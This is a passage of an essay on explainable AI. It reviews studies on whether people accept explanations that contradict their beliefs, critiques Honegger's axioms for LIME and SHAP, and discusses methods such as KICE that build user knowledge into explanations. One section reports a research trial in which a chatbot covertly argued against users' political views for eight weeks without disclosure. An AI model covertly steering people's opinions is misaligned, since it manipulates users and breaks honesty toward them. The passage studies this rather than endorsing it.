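The experiment closest to the homeowner's situation used LIME. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) paid 607 people to play a lending game. In each round, a player could keep ten units of money or lend them to a stranger. Lending doubled the player's money if the borrower repaid and left the player with nothing otherwise. Players saw ten traits of each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. They first made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model's predictions, and finally decided again, without help, about the first ten borrowers. About half the players also saw LIME's explanation of each prediction, drawn as red and green bars. Players weren't told during the game whether borrowers had repaid, so they couldn't learn from the results which traits mattered.

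The bars showed that the model relied most on competitiveness, which counted against repayment, and very little on agreeableness, which was among the traits that players had relied on most. While players could see the bars, the influence of competitiveness on their decisions rose by 7.9 percentage points per standard deviation compared with players who saw only the predictions, and the influence of agreeableness fell by 4.7. After the explanations stopped, players continued to give extra weight to competitiveness, patience and gender, all of which they had already thought relevant, but agreeableness went back to being as important as before.

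Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, perhaps because people better remember explanations that support what they think. People might instead find it easier to start using a trait than to stop, but that does not fit all the results, since players did permanently give less weight to openness, a trait they had relied on much less at the start. The strength of the original belief therefore seems to matter, although a comparison of two traits is weak evidence for this. Players who had not ranked agreeableness as the most useful trait seemed more willing to give it up than those who had, but the difference was not statistically significant.

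Only players who guessed that the model was right at least 75% of the time learned much from the explanations, and even they went back to relying on agreeableness. The model was right about 70% of the time on these borrowers, so some caution was sensible. Still, players acted on contrary explanations for as long as they could see them, which is evidence against the claim that people ignore such explanations. The changes that lasted mostly fit what players already believed. That is a worry when the belief is a stereotype, since the bars also made players more reluctant to lend to men.

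A field experiment found that explanations that contradict people's beliefs can lead to worse decisions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. A model rated each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more, and the counsellor could keep the rating or change it. At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw six features that were important according to SHAP. The model tended to link a college education with a higher risk, but counsellors tended to lower the rating of people who had been to college.

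The researchers analysed 5,728 cases the model had rated as high risk. When the explanation did not mention college, counsellors who saw it were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the rating. When it did mention college, their accuracy fell by about another ten points, mostly because of cases where they overruled the model. Seeing college in the explanation also made counsellors more confident when they kept the model's rating and less confident when they changed it, so they had clearly noticed the conflict. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew their attention away from other features they should have considered.

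This is a real drawback of contradicting people, though its size is uncertain. The researchers assigned whole job centres to the two conditions, only three to each, so some of the difference may come from the centres themselves. They also inferred what counsellors believed about college from how those without explanations behaved, instead of asking them. Much of the follow-up period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when a college education may have predicted someone's prospects less well than usual. Wan and colleagues accept that in another setting the counsellors might have information that the model lacks, and that explanations that contradict their beliefs could then improve decisions.

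Other experiments record a person's answer, show them an AI's answer with an explanation, and let them decide again. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they were not simply obeying it, but they were far from good at telling when it was right. They were much more likely to switch if the AI described the important features in a paragraph of text than if it gave no explanation, while highlighting the same features in the data had no clear effect.

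The same experiment also suggests that people are more likely to ignore an explanation when it *agrees* with them. Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI's answer matched their own. To test attention in one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who were given it didn't follow it. All of them had already given the same answer as the AI. Spillner and colleagues first took the failures as a sign that people weren't trying, but the participants' accuracy suggested otherwise. Apparently, they saw no reason to read an explanation of something they already thought.

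Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical advice. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses, and then heard a recorded recommendation with two or three sentences of explanation. By design, half of the recordings contradicted the participant's choice. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of those trials, compared with 1.2% of the trials where the recording agreed with them. They took almost twice as long to decide after a contradiction. On a seven-point scale, agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points, while contradiction lowered it by 0.09.

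Röthlingshöfer and colleagues regard the difference in confidence as the clearest sign of confirmation bias. But the average after a contradiction combines two groups. Participants who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence in it. Those who switched reported their confidence in the new diagnosis, which was 0.24 points higher than their confidence in the old one had been. They had presumably lost much of their confidence in the old diagnosis, but the measure doesn't record that. Comparing only the participants who kept their diagnosis doesn't solve the problem, because the contradiction moved them least. So people probably do respond more strongly to agreement than to contradiction, but by less than the two averages suggest.

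People also change their answers on political questions, at least when classifying someone else's writing. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 participants to label news articles as left, centre or right, which produced 372 judgements, and then showed them a label and an explanation from GPT-4o. When participants had first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its label in 32 of 76 cases after a detailed explanation, compared with 10 of 68 after a single sentence. The AI labelled some articles differently in the two conditions, but the difference in adoption remained when the researchers excluded those articles. One participant wrote, "I understand the AI's reasoning, but I disagree with the conclusion." A count of changed labels cannot distinguish this participant, who considered the explanation and rejected it, from someone who ignored it.

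In these last three experiments, people had held their opinions for only a minute or so, and probably few cared much about them. The high rates of switching are therefore weak evidence about beliefs that people have held for years. But they suggest that people can easily miss errors when nothing prompts them to check again. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who knew that an AI was usually right became more confident in its answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

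### What changes people's minds?

When people do accept a fact that contradicts their beliefs, they often change more than they have to. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025), 62 participants read sets of everyday statements along with new information that conflicted with them, and had to explain the conflict. One set included the rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate. If someone is said to be worried but can concentrate perfectly well, either the rule has an exception or the person is not really worried. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% changed or dropped the general rule, for example by suggesting that some people cope well with worry.

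A second experiment gave 60 other participants explanations of this kind from what the researchers described as a trustworthy source, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or several statements at once. A third experiment, also with 60 participants, replaced the general rules with specific cases. In the simplest problems, one change would have removed the conflict, but participants made 2.14 changes on average.

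Vasileiou and colleagues supplied participants' original beliefs and intended participants to accept the contrary information, so their study does not show that people readily accept such information. It does show what an explanation can add once someone has accepted a fact that contradicts their belief. The homeowner could keep most of his belief if he learned that size raises prices unless the house is too expensive to heat. A negative bar beside "size" shows him the contradictory fact but not the exception that explains it.

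Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they are people's own beliefs and many people hold them strongly. In experiments from 2024, Costello and colleagues had believers discuss their theory with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for this kind of research. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average fall of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations.

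*Just the Facts* investigates why this works, in two experiments with 2,193 people. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. An AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the AI. The analysis included only people who had started at 50 or above. Costello and colleagues then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also had the AI write shorter replies, inform people instead of persuading them, or send a single message instead of having a conversation. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect.

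Telling the AI to persuade people without using evidence or arguments did reduce the effect. A friendly manner and a neutral appearance seem to have mattered much less than whether the AI gave people a reason to think they were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply refuse to listen to explanations that contradict their beliefs. It also suggests that an explainer can be open about disagreeing.

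The experiments did not separately test whether the AI succeeded because it answered each person's own reasons. Even the single message responded to what the participant had written, and no condition gave everyone the same arguments. In a study of political persuasion, Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the recipient nor discussing it with them was much more persuasive than one generic message. However, tailoring a message to someone's characteristics is not quite the same as answering their objections. For a conspiracy theory in particular, a generic message might fail to address the evidence that the person finds convincing.

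Political views also move, though usually by less. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which a conversation of about six minutes shifted American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a hundred-point scale. People who identified strongly with a party also shifted.

Velez and colleagues compared arguing openly against people's views with doing so covertly. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built, and chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the issue. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

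That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point. The open conversation changed opinions even though participants could tell it was an attempt to persuade them.

The figure of 21 points is probably close to the most one could expect. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have settled views on it, and they measured the effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test on opinions about social media, a smaller effect of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks. The covert approach failed partly because 40% of the people in that group never encountered an argument about basic income, but even those who did moved by only about 0.07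 standard deviations. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. A passing remark may be too little to change a view, even when nobody objects to it.

### What is left of the premise?

The evidence supports a weaker premise than Molnar's. People usually notice an explanation that contradicts their beliefs, and often spend longer on it than on one that agrees with them. They give it less weight the more firmly they hold the belief it contradicts, sometimes with good reason, and may return to that belief once the explanation is gone. The explanation can also make them more certain of the belief, but this seems to be rare.

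The homeowner will probably not ignore "size lowered the prediction", but it is unlikely to change a belief he has held for years. The large changes of mind came from conversations that offered evidence about the world. A feature attribution describes only what the model did, so he has no particular reason to change his view of the market unless he trusts the model or learns why size might matter in this case. If he were told that size *raised* the prediction, which fits his belief, he would accept the explanation sooner, but he would also be less likely to read it carefully and notice that it was false.

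## Why might explanation methods have to leave prior beliefs out?

Honegger's objection to coherence with prior beliefs takes up three sentences of his master's thesis, in a section that draws largely on Molnar's list of what makes a good explanation. The thesis is mainly about how to compare explanation methods, and Honegger neither defends the objection at length nor tests it. The full argument needs more steps than he gives.

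1. People often ignore information that does not match what they already know, so they are more likely to accept an explanation that agrees with it.
2. What people know often holds only in a specific domain.
3. An explanation method should serve every domain. (Unstated.)
4. A method with a belief built in will also apply it where it is false, and will then give false explanations. (Unstated.)
5. A false explanation that people accept is worse than a true one that they resist. (Unstated.)
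6. It is therefore counter-productive to build prior beliefs into an explanation method.

Other parts of the thesis support the unstated steps. Just before the passage, Honegger sets aside another item on Molnar's list, that an explanation should suit its social context, because it is difficult to turn into a "generalizable" framework. He wrote the thesis with a data science consultancy whose clients ranged from small firms to some of Germany's largest companies, so a method tied to one client's assumptions would presumably have been of little use. Step 5 is supported by his two main reasons for using explanation methods, which are that they help people detect faulty models and biased data and that they let people learn from patterns the model has found. An explanation that can never contradict its reader is of little use for either purpose.

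The experiments suggest that Step 1 is too large a concession to the other side. People usually notice when an explanation contradicts their beliefs and give it some weight, so leaving those beliefs out does less harm than Honegger assumes. He also overstates the conflict between coherence and truthfulness by calling it a trade-off. They conflict only when the listener's belief is false, so the argument depends on how often that happens and how much those cases matter.

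### What Honegger measured instead

Honegger proposed three requirements, which he calls axioms, for feature attribution methods. The first two are identity, which demands that identical inputs get identical explanations, and separability, which demands that different inputs get different ones. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are two inputs, $\varepsilon_a$ and $\varepsilon_b$ are their explanations, and $d$ is a measure of distance, then

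$$\text{identity: } d(x_a, x_b) = 0 \Rightarrow d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) = 0$$

$$\text{separability: } d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0 \Rightarrow d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) > 0$$

Separability has an exception. If two card payments differ only in the weather on the day, and the fraud-detection model doesn't use the weather, they should get the same explanation. Honegger deals with this by assuming that the model has no more features than it needs.

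The remaining axiom, stability, is that similar inputs should get similar explanations. For a model that predicts house prices, one picks a house, ranks the other houses by how much they differ from it, and then ranks their explanations by how much they differ from its explanation. The two rankings must be positively correlated for every house. For a model that predicts classes, one groups the explanations into as many clusters as there are classes, and inputs with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster.

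Honegger tested LIME and SHAP on two public datasets. One held the sale prices of more than 21,000 homes around Seattle, and he checked the explanations of 5,355 predictions. The other recorded which of four machine components failed, if any. There he explained 218,115 predictions of a model built from decision trees, but only 5,456 predictions of a neural network, because SHAP needed over five minutes to explain each one. The table gives the share of checks that each method passed.

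| Data and model | Method | Identity | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, decision trees | LIME | 0% | 99.9995% | 99.93% |
| House prices, decision trees | SHAP | 100% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| Machine failures, decision trees | LIME | 0% | 88.69% | 99.92% |
| Machine failures, decision trees | SHAP | 100% | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| Machine failures, neural network | LIME | 0% | 100% | 99.52% |
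| Machine failures, neural network | SHAP | 100% | 100% | 99.96% |

LIME fails identity every time because it generates its variants of the input at random. Honegger counts this as a failure even though a user can make the results repeatable by fixing the starting point of the random numbers. LIME scores slightly higher than SHAP only on stability, and that lead comes from the "no failure" class, which is hundreds of times more common than any of the four kinds of failure. For each of those four, SHAP's explanations matched the predicted classes better. The pass rates also understate the gap on house prices, where the average rank correlation was 0.70 for SHAP and 0.49 for LIME.

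The axioms compare inputs, predictions and explanations. None of them refers to a user, so a method gets the same score whether its reader is a surveyor or a first-time buyer. Honegger writes that the axioms "ground on human intuition", but this is intuition about explanations in general, not the prior beliefs about a subject that he wanted to leave out. Someone who knows nothing about houses can still expect the same question to get the same answer, and that expectation does not favour any particular answer about size.

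The axioms do not refer to truth either, which is a more serious problem for a thesis that rejects coherence for the sake of truthfulness. Suppose a faulty copy of SHAP reverses the sign of every number, so that whatever raised a price appears to have lowered it. The distances between explanations stay the same, so the faulty copy scores exactly as well as the original. A method that ignores the model and credits every house with a fixed sum per square metre would also do well, because it would give identical houses identical explanations and similar houses similar ones. The axioms therefore could not detect the fixed belief that Honegger warns against.

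He accepts that an explanation can meet the axioms without being interpretable, and he lists the lack of a test with real people as a limitation of his study. Yet he concludes that SHAP's explanations are more accurate than LIME's, which these scores cannot establish. He cites in support a user study by Lundberg and Lee, who hold that good explanations should agree with the ones humans give.

Some violations may also be harmless. A decision tree treats all sizes between two of its thresholds alike, so two houses of slightly different sizes can rightly get the same explanation. The stability axiom for classes can penalise a good method. A model may predict that one component will fail because it is old and another because it vibrates too much, and the explanations of those two predictions should differ.

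Later research confirms that an explanation method can be consistent without having high fidelity. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) measured both properties for LIME and SHAP on models of business and hospital processes. SHAP had a perfect stability score of 1.00, while LIME's scores for picking a stable set of features ranged from 0.20 to 0.81 in one set-up. But both methods had only low to moderate fidelity, and SHAP's was generally only slightly higher. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also finds SHAP more stable, though it uses "separability" to describe how clearly a method ranks the features.

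Others have adopted Honegger's checks with reservations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures for evaluating explanations into 41 groups. In the accompanying online catalogue, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) cites Honegger for the identity check but points out that only methods with a random element need it. In *Evaluating as a human*, Kapteijns (2023) cites research in which LIME gave the best explanations for some tasks despite failing the identity check. Kapteijns also developed a method that brings people's expectations back into the evaluation by scoring explanations of text classifiers using keywords people choose beforehand, such as "flood" for texts about floods.

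### A belief that is right for 950 houses out of 1,000

The axioms cannot settle whether Honegger was right about beliefs, so the argument needs a separate test. Suppose a model predicts the prices of 1,000 houses, and extra size raises the prediction for 950 of them and lowers it for 50. An explanation method that always gives "bigger costs more" would get the direction right for 950 houses, so its overall score would look excellent. But it would be wrong for the 50 houses whose owners had something to learn, since the other 950 owners already believed that bigger houses cost more.

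Another method has no built-in belief and gets the direction wrong for one house in ten. It is right about only 900 houses, but it is right about 45 of the 50 unusual ones. It also wrongly states that size lowered the prediction for 95 ordinary houses. In total, it says that size lowered the prediction for 140 houses, and this is true of 45 of them. An owner who reads this statement should therefore raise his estimate that it is true of his house from 5% to 32%, which may be enough to justify a second check. The fixed method's output should leave his estimate at 5%, because he would have read the same thing either way.

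However, the same figures can support using the belief. Someone who knows that 95% of the effects are positive, and has a single result from the error-prone method, should guess "positive" every time and will be right about 950 houses. The belief therefore helps if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible about individual houses, but it removes every case where the model does something odd, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to find those cases. A developer looking for faults would probably accept 95 false alarms to find 45 real cases, while an estate agent who has to answer a complaint after each false alarm might not.

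The belief also helps only while the proportions stay the same. In another city, the model might have learned that extra size lowers the price of 600 houses out of 1,000, perhaps because large houses there are expensive to heat. The fixed method would then be right only 400 times, while the error-prone method would still be right about 900 times, because its accuracy doesn't depend on how common each direction is. Honegger has this kind of failure in mind when he writes that people's knowledge holds only in a specific domain. But a belief can also fail inside its own domain, as it did for the 50 unusual houses in the first city, and those failures are easy to miss because the belief is usually right there.

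### Counting the same belief twice

An explanation method that excludes prior beliefs leaves readers to weigh the evidence against what they already think. If the method has already factored in their beliefs, readers who do this will count those beliefs twice.

Suppose the owner of a cheap house thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that its location explains the low prediction and 0.2 that its size does, and considers no other cause. A tool reruns the model on a slightly smaller version of the house, and the predicted price goes up. That result has a probability of 0.1 if location is the cause and 0.6 if size is. If the tool simply passes on this evidence $E$, the owner should conclude that

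$$P(\text{size} \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.60$$

Now suppose the tool has the same priors built in. It multiplies them by the evidence and shows a strength of 0.12 for size and 0.08 for location. The owner takes these numbers for plain evidence and applies his own priors to them:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.12}{0.2 \times 0.12 + 0.8 \times 0.08} = \frac{0.024}{0.088} \approx 0.27$$

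The evidence favoured size by six to one, which was enough to make size the more likely cause. But the owner ends up 73% sure that the cause is location, and believes he has taken the evidence into account.

If the tool labelled its output as a conclusion, the owner could avoid the mistake by accepting the 0.60 without adjusting it further. But that works only for someone who shares the tool's priors. A surveyor who began by thinking the two causes equally likely should reach 0.86 from the plain evidence, but the tool's conclusion would give her 0.60. Beliefs therefore differ between users as well as between domains, which is a second reason, not mentioned by Honegger, for his demand for general applicability. Both the owner and the surveyor can use the plain evidence.

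The numbers from LIME and SHAP are not probabilities, and few owners do this arithmetic in their heads. The example shows the direction of the error. Its size in practice would depend on how much weight people give to an explanation.

### The pneumonia model

About twenty years before the 2015 model, researchers first found that asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

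The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned rules people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying. Patients with asthma had died less often because they received aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent other patients with asthma home without that treatment.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma feature, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

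Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted risk, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. A doctor can look at each $f$ as a graph, so the model needs no separate explanation method. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these patients, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with either of these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and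 recommended investigating before removing or redrawing the graphs.

If the researchers of the 1990s had explained their neural networks with a method that had "asthma raises the risk" built in, doctors would have read a statement that was true of the disease but false of the networks, and they would probably have approved it. The belief was true, well founded and about the disease the model dealt with, yet building it into the explanation would have hidden a dangerous fault. This differs from Honegger's reason for leaving beliefs out, which is that they can be applied outside their domain.

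The doctors' knowledge was still essential, because someone who did not know that asthma is dangerous for these patients would have seen nothing wrong with the rule. The discovery required both an accurate account of the model and a reader whose beliefs could conflict with it. The researchers then used the same knowledge to correct the logistic regression, changing its predictions rather than the account of the model.

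The doctors would have had a harder task with a black box. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, people cannot reliably tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a faulty explanation method. They might lose trust in a good model or, worse, gain trust in a bad one. But if a method always agrees with its users, nothing surprises them, so nobody investigates even when the model or the method is at fault.

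### How far does the argument reach?

Steps 3 and 4 count against having a designer fix one belief in advance for everyone. They are weaker against a method that lets each user enter a belief, as LIME already lets each user choose the width of the neighbourhood. Such a method could be used in any domain. BayLIME and KICE both take users' knowledge as an input. BayLIME combines this prior knowledge with LIME's results, and KICE uses it in counterfactual explanations.

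Whether an adjustable belief does harm depends on whether evidence can overturn it. For one of the 50 unusual houses, a method might start from the belief that there is only a 5% chance that size lowers the prediction. If a test that is right nine times in ten indicates that size does lower it, the chance rises to 32%. A second, independent result that agrees raises it to 81%, and the method now contradicts the belief it started with. No number of results would change a fixed belief. But after only the first result, even the method with the adjustable belief would still report that size probably raised the prediction, and its user could not know that the evidence pointed the other way unless the method also showed its result without the belief.

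The argument also applies to tools made for a single subject, because the right prior beliefs can differ between uses within that subject, as the asthma case shows. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a set of slides, Caruana describes the original pneumonia model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and under that care asthma does go with a lower risk. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. The belief that asthma raises the risk is therefore right for the doctor but wrong for the insurer, even though the patients and the model are the same.

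Changing the data can also change what a model learns about the same disease. Weld and Bansal suggest that if the researchers added a feature closely correlated with asthma and retrained the model, it would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. A fixed explanation saying that asthma raises the risk would therefore be wrong about the old model but right about the new one.

A single-domain tool can still safely use knowledge that does not determine the answer. Caruana and colleagues recommend presenting a model's graphs in the groupings that experts are used to when there are fewer than about 50. This helps a doctor find the asthma graph faster without changing the slope the model learned.

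Honegger's argument is also about people's knowledge of the world, and it does not apply to everything they know about the model. Suppose developers have forced a model never to lower a house's predicted price as its size grows. If LIME then attributes a lower prediction to extra size, the developers know the explanation is wrong, perhaps because of a poor fit or an unlucky sample. Correcting it would increase its fidelity. SHAP already has a rule of this kind, which assigns zero to any feature that never changes the prediction. The rule works equally well for models of house prices and pneumonia because it does not depend on facts about either subject.

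Most users do not have such knowledge. An owner who assumes that the model has learned that bigger houses cost more is relying only on his own belief about the market. The researchers of the 1990s had better grounds for thinking that their neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, since another model had learned it from patients' records. That was reason enough to keep the networks out of hospitals, but it was still an inference. An explanation method that assumed it was correct would have reported the pattern even if the networks had not learned it.

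## What happens to the truth when prior knowledge is built into an explanation or a model?

There are three ways to make an explanation fit a listener's belief. An explanation method can choose, from several explanations that are all true of the model, the one that suits the listener. The owner of the cheap house would then hear about the neighbourhood instead of the size. The method can also let the belief alter what the explanation states, so that the owner would hear that size raised a prediction which it in fact lowered. Or the developers can change the model itself so that a faithful explanation agrees with the belief. The owner would then get a prediction from a different model, in which size can never lower a price.

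### Choosing among true explanations

A general recipe for taking account of the listener comes from Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*. Most explanation methods already search for the explanation with the lowest score on some measure of badness. The recipe adds a score for how poorly the explanation fits the user:

$$e^* = \underset{e}{\arg\min}\; agg\big(penalty_x(e),\ incompatibility_x(e, E)\big)$$

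Here $x$ is the case to explain, $e$ is a candidate explanation, $E$ is the user's knowledge, and $agg$ is a rule for combining the two scores. For a method like LIME, the penalty is the simple model's error in imitating the black box. For a counterfactual explanation, it is the distance between the original case and the changed one.

"Fitting the user" can mean two opposite things. The incompatibility score can count the features in the explanation that the user doesn't know, which favours explanations in the user's own terms, or the features that the user does know, which favours explanations that add something. Jeyasothy's doctoral thesis, *Génération d’explications post-hoc personnalisées* (2024), gives the example of a model that has classified a vegetable as a carrot. One explanation is that the vegetable is orange and tastes sweet, and another is that it is high in provitamin A and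 sucrose. A layperson and an expert might both list colour and taste as what they know, but the layperson wants the explanation that uses those features, while the expert wants the other one because it adds information.

"Knowledge" here mostly means a list of features, without the user's beliefs about what those features do, so the recipe in this form adapts to the listener's vocabulary more than to their opinions. An owner who lists "size" will get an explanation about size, but the explanation may well be that a smaller house would have got a higher prediction.

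KICE, the method that Jeyasothy and colleagues built on the recipe, produces counterfactuals in the user's terms. Its penalty is the squared distance between the original case and the changed one, and its incompatibility score is the part of that squared distance that lies along unknown features. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second score matters:

$$cost(e) = \sum_{i}(x_i-e_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i \notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

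A squared unit of change therefore adds 1 to the penalty along a known feature and $1+\lambda$ along an unknown one. To find the counterfactual with the lowest penalty, KICE generates random points around the original case, inside an ellipse that extends further along the known features, and enlarges the ellipse until a point gets a different prediction.

Suppose a model labels a house "expensive" once $a + 3b$ reaches 3. The owner understands $a$, a score for the number of rooms, but has never heard of $b$, a technical score for how well the walls hold heat. The house starts at (0, 0), and the owner asks what would make it expensive. The cheapest point on the line $a + 3b = 3$ minimises $a^2 + (1+\lambda)b^2$, which gives

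$$a = \frac{3(1+\lambda)}{10+\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{9}{10+\lambda}$$

| $\lambda$ | Change in rooms score | Change in heat score | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 1.58 | 0.47 | 1.65 |
| 90 | 2.73 | 0.09 | 2.73 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Every row is true of the model, since each change would make the label "expensive". But the model responds three times as strongly to the heat score as to the rooms score, and the heat score disappears from the explanation. An owner who reads the last row might plan an extension without learning that one unit of the heat score would have worked in place of three units of rooms. People also often read a counterfactual as "this is the smallest change that would work", and only the first row is true on that reading.

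Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with a method that ignores the user and a strict method that changes only known features. On a breast cancer dataset, the squared distance averaged 8.82 for the method that ignores the user, 10.74 for KICE and 22.42 for the strict method. The part along unknown features was 7.27, 1.25 and zero, respectively. Compared with ignoring the user, KICE reduced this part by 83% while increasing the total squared distance by 22%, which seems a worthwhile trade-off. The strict method had no answer for 11% of the breast cancer cases and 20% of those in an artificial dataset, because changing only the known features could not alter the prediction. The averages exclude these cases.

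The researchers simulated all the users by training a small decision tree on each dataset and treating the features it used as the ones the user knew. A decision tree picks features that predict well, so the simulated users knew much of what mattered. The features real people know may be less predictive, and an explanation restricted to them would then require bigger changes.

An example in the thesis, using Californian housing data, shows how much two true explanations can differ. The imaginary user knew about rooms, bedrooms and residents' income. To change the predicted class of one group of homes, the method that ignores the user's knowledge moved them 1.6 degrees west and 0.8 degrees south, made them six years older and added a fifth of a bedroom per household, among other changes. KICE kept the location the same, made the homes three years newer and removed about two thirds of a bedroom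 per household. Both explanations describe the same model and homes, but they change age and bedrooms in opposite directions, and a reader of KICE's version would not learn that location matters.

The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to choose. When Jeyasothy raised it in small steps for one case, the explanation shifted gradually. For another case, the explanation barely changed until $\lambda$ reached a value between 1.2 and 1.5, then jumped to a completely different counterfactual. An ordinary user could hardly predict this. *Knowledge Integration in XAI with Gödel Integrals* therefore replaces the weighted sum with more expressive ways of combining the two scores. Another variant in the thesis, rKICE, accepts rules such as "homes in this area with low-income residents are cheap", and personalises the counterfactual only when the user's rule and the model disagree. Jeyasothy reasons that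 a user whose own rule gives the same answer as the model already has an explanation, but the model may have reached that answer for another reason.

*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* represents each user's expertise and background knowledge as weights on a network of linked concepts, and uses these weights to personalise rule-based explanations.

Jeyasothy warns that an explanation drawing on what people know may gain their trust without representing the model, a risk that Lakkaraju and Bastani tested with real users. Jeyasothy therefore wants researchers to measure how well an explanation describes the model separately from how well it suits the user. KICE's weighted sum merges the two into a single number, although the experiments report both.

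### Knowledge that is not one person's opinion

Some of the prior knowledge that developers build into explanations is more fact than belief, such as that every Paris postcode starts with 75. Without such knowledge, a method might describe a house in Paris with the postcode 94000, or generate an explanation that a seller's house would be worth more in another town. Both statements could be true of the model, since a model will return a prediction even for a house that can't exist, but neither would help the seller.

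Jeyasothy and colleagues describe three earlier methods that add such knowledge. In one, Ustun and colleagues restrict counterfactuals to changes a person can make, so that no rejected loan applicant is told to become younger. This is equivalent to giving every impossible change an enormous incompatibility score in the general recipe. In another, Mahajan and colleagues account for how features affect each other, and penalise but do not forbid combinations such as a bigger budget with a lower salary.

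These constraints help any user, and they are mostly correct, such as the rule that people can't get younger. But they can also hide how a model makes decisions. If a lending model marks applicants down for their age, a rule against suggesting impossible changes also keeps age out of every explanation they see. They learn how to get a loan without learning that the model may have discriminated against them. Counterfactuals limited to possible actions are therefore useful for showing people what they can do, but poor at explaining why a decision was made.

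Frye and colleagues use knowledge about the direction of cause and effect to weight the calculation of feature attributions. For the 480k house, averaging over both orders gave 50k to size and 30k to location. Suppose location influences size, because plots on the edge of town have space for larger houses. Then only the order that adds location first follows the direction of cause, and it gives 55k to size and 25k to location. If size influenced location instead, the figures would be 45k for size and 35k for location. All three pairs come from the same model and add up to 80k, but each depends on a different assumption about the housing market. Someone who reads a pair as a causal explanation needs its assumption to be true.

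### Changing what the explanation states

KICE can leave out what matters most to the model, but it does not misstate how the model would respond. The same approach affects feature attributions differently, because each number in an attribution is meant to describe the model. *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a second method, KISM, which fits a simple model around the case, as LIME does, but adds a penalty for any weight on a feature the user doesn't know.

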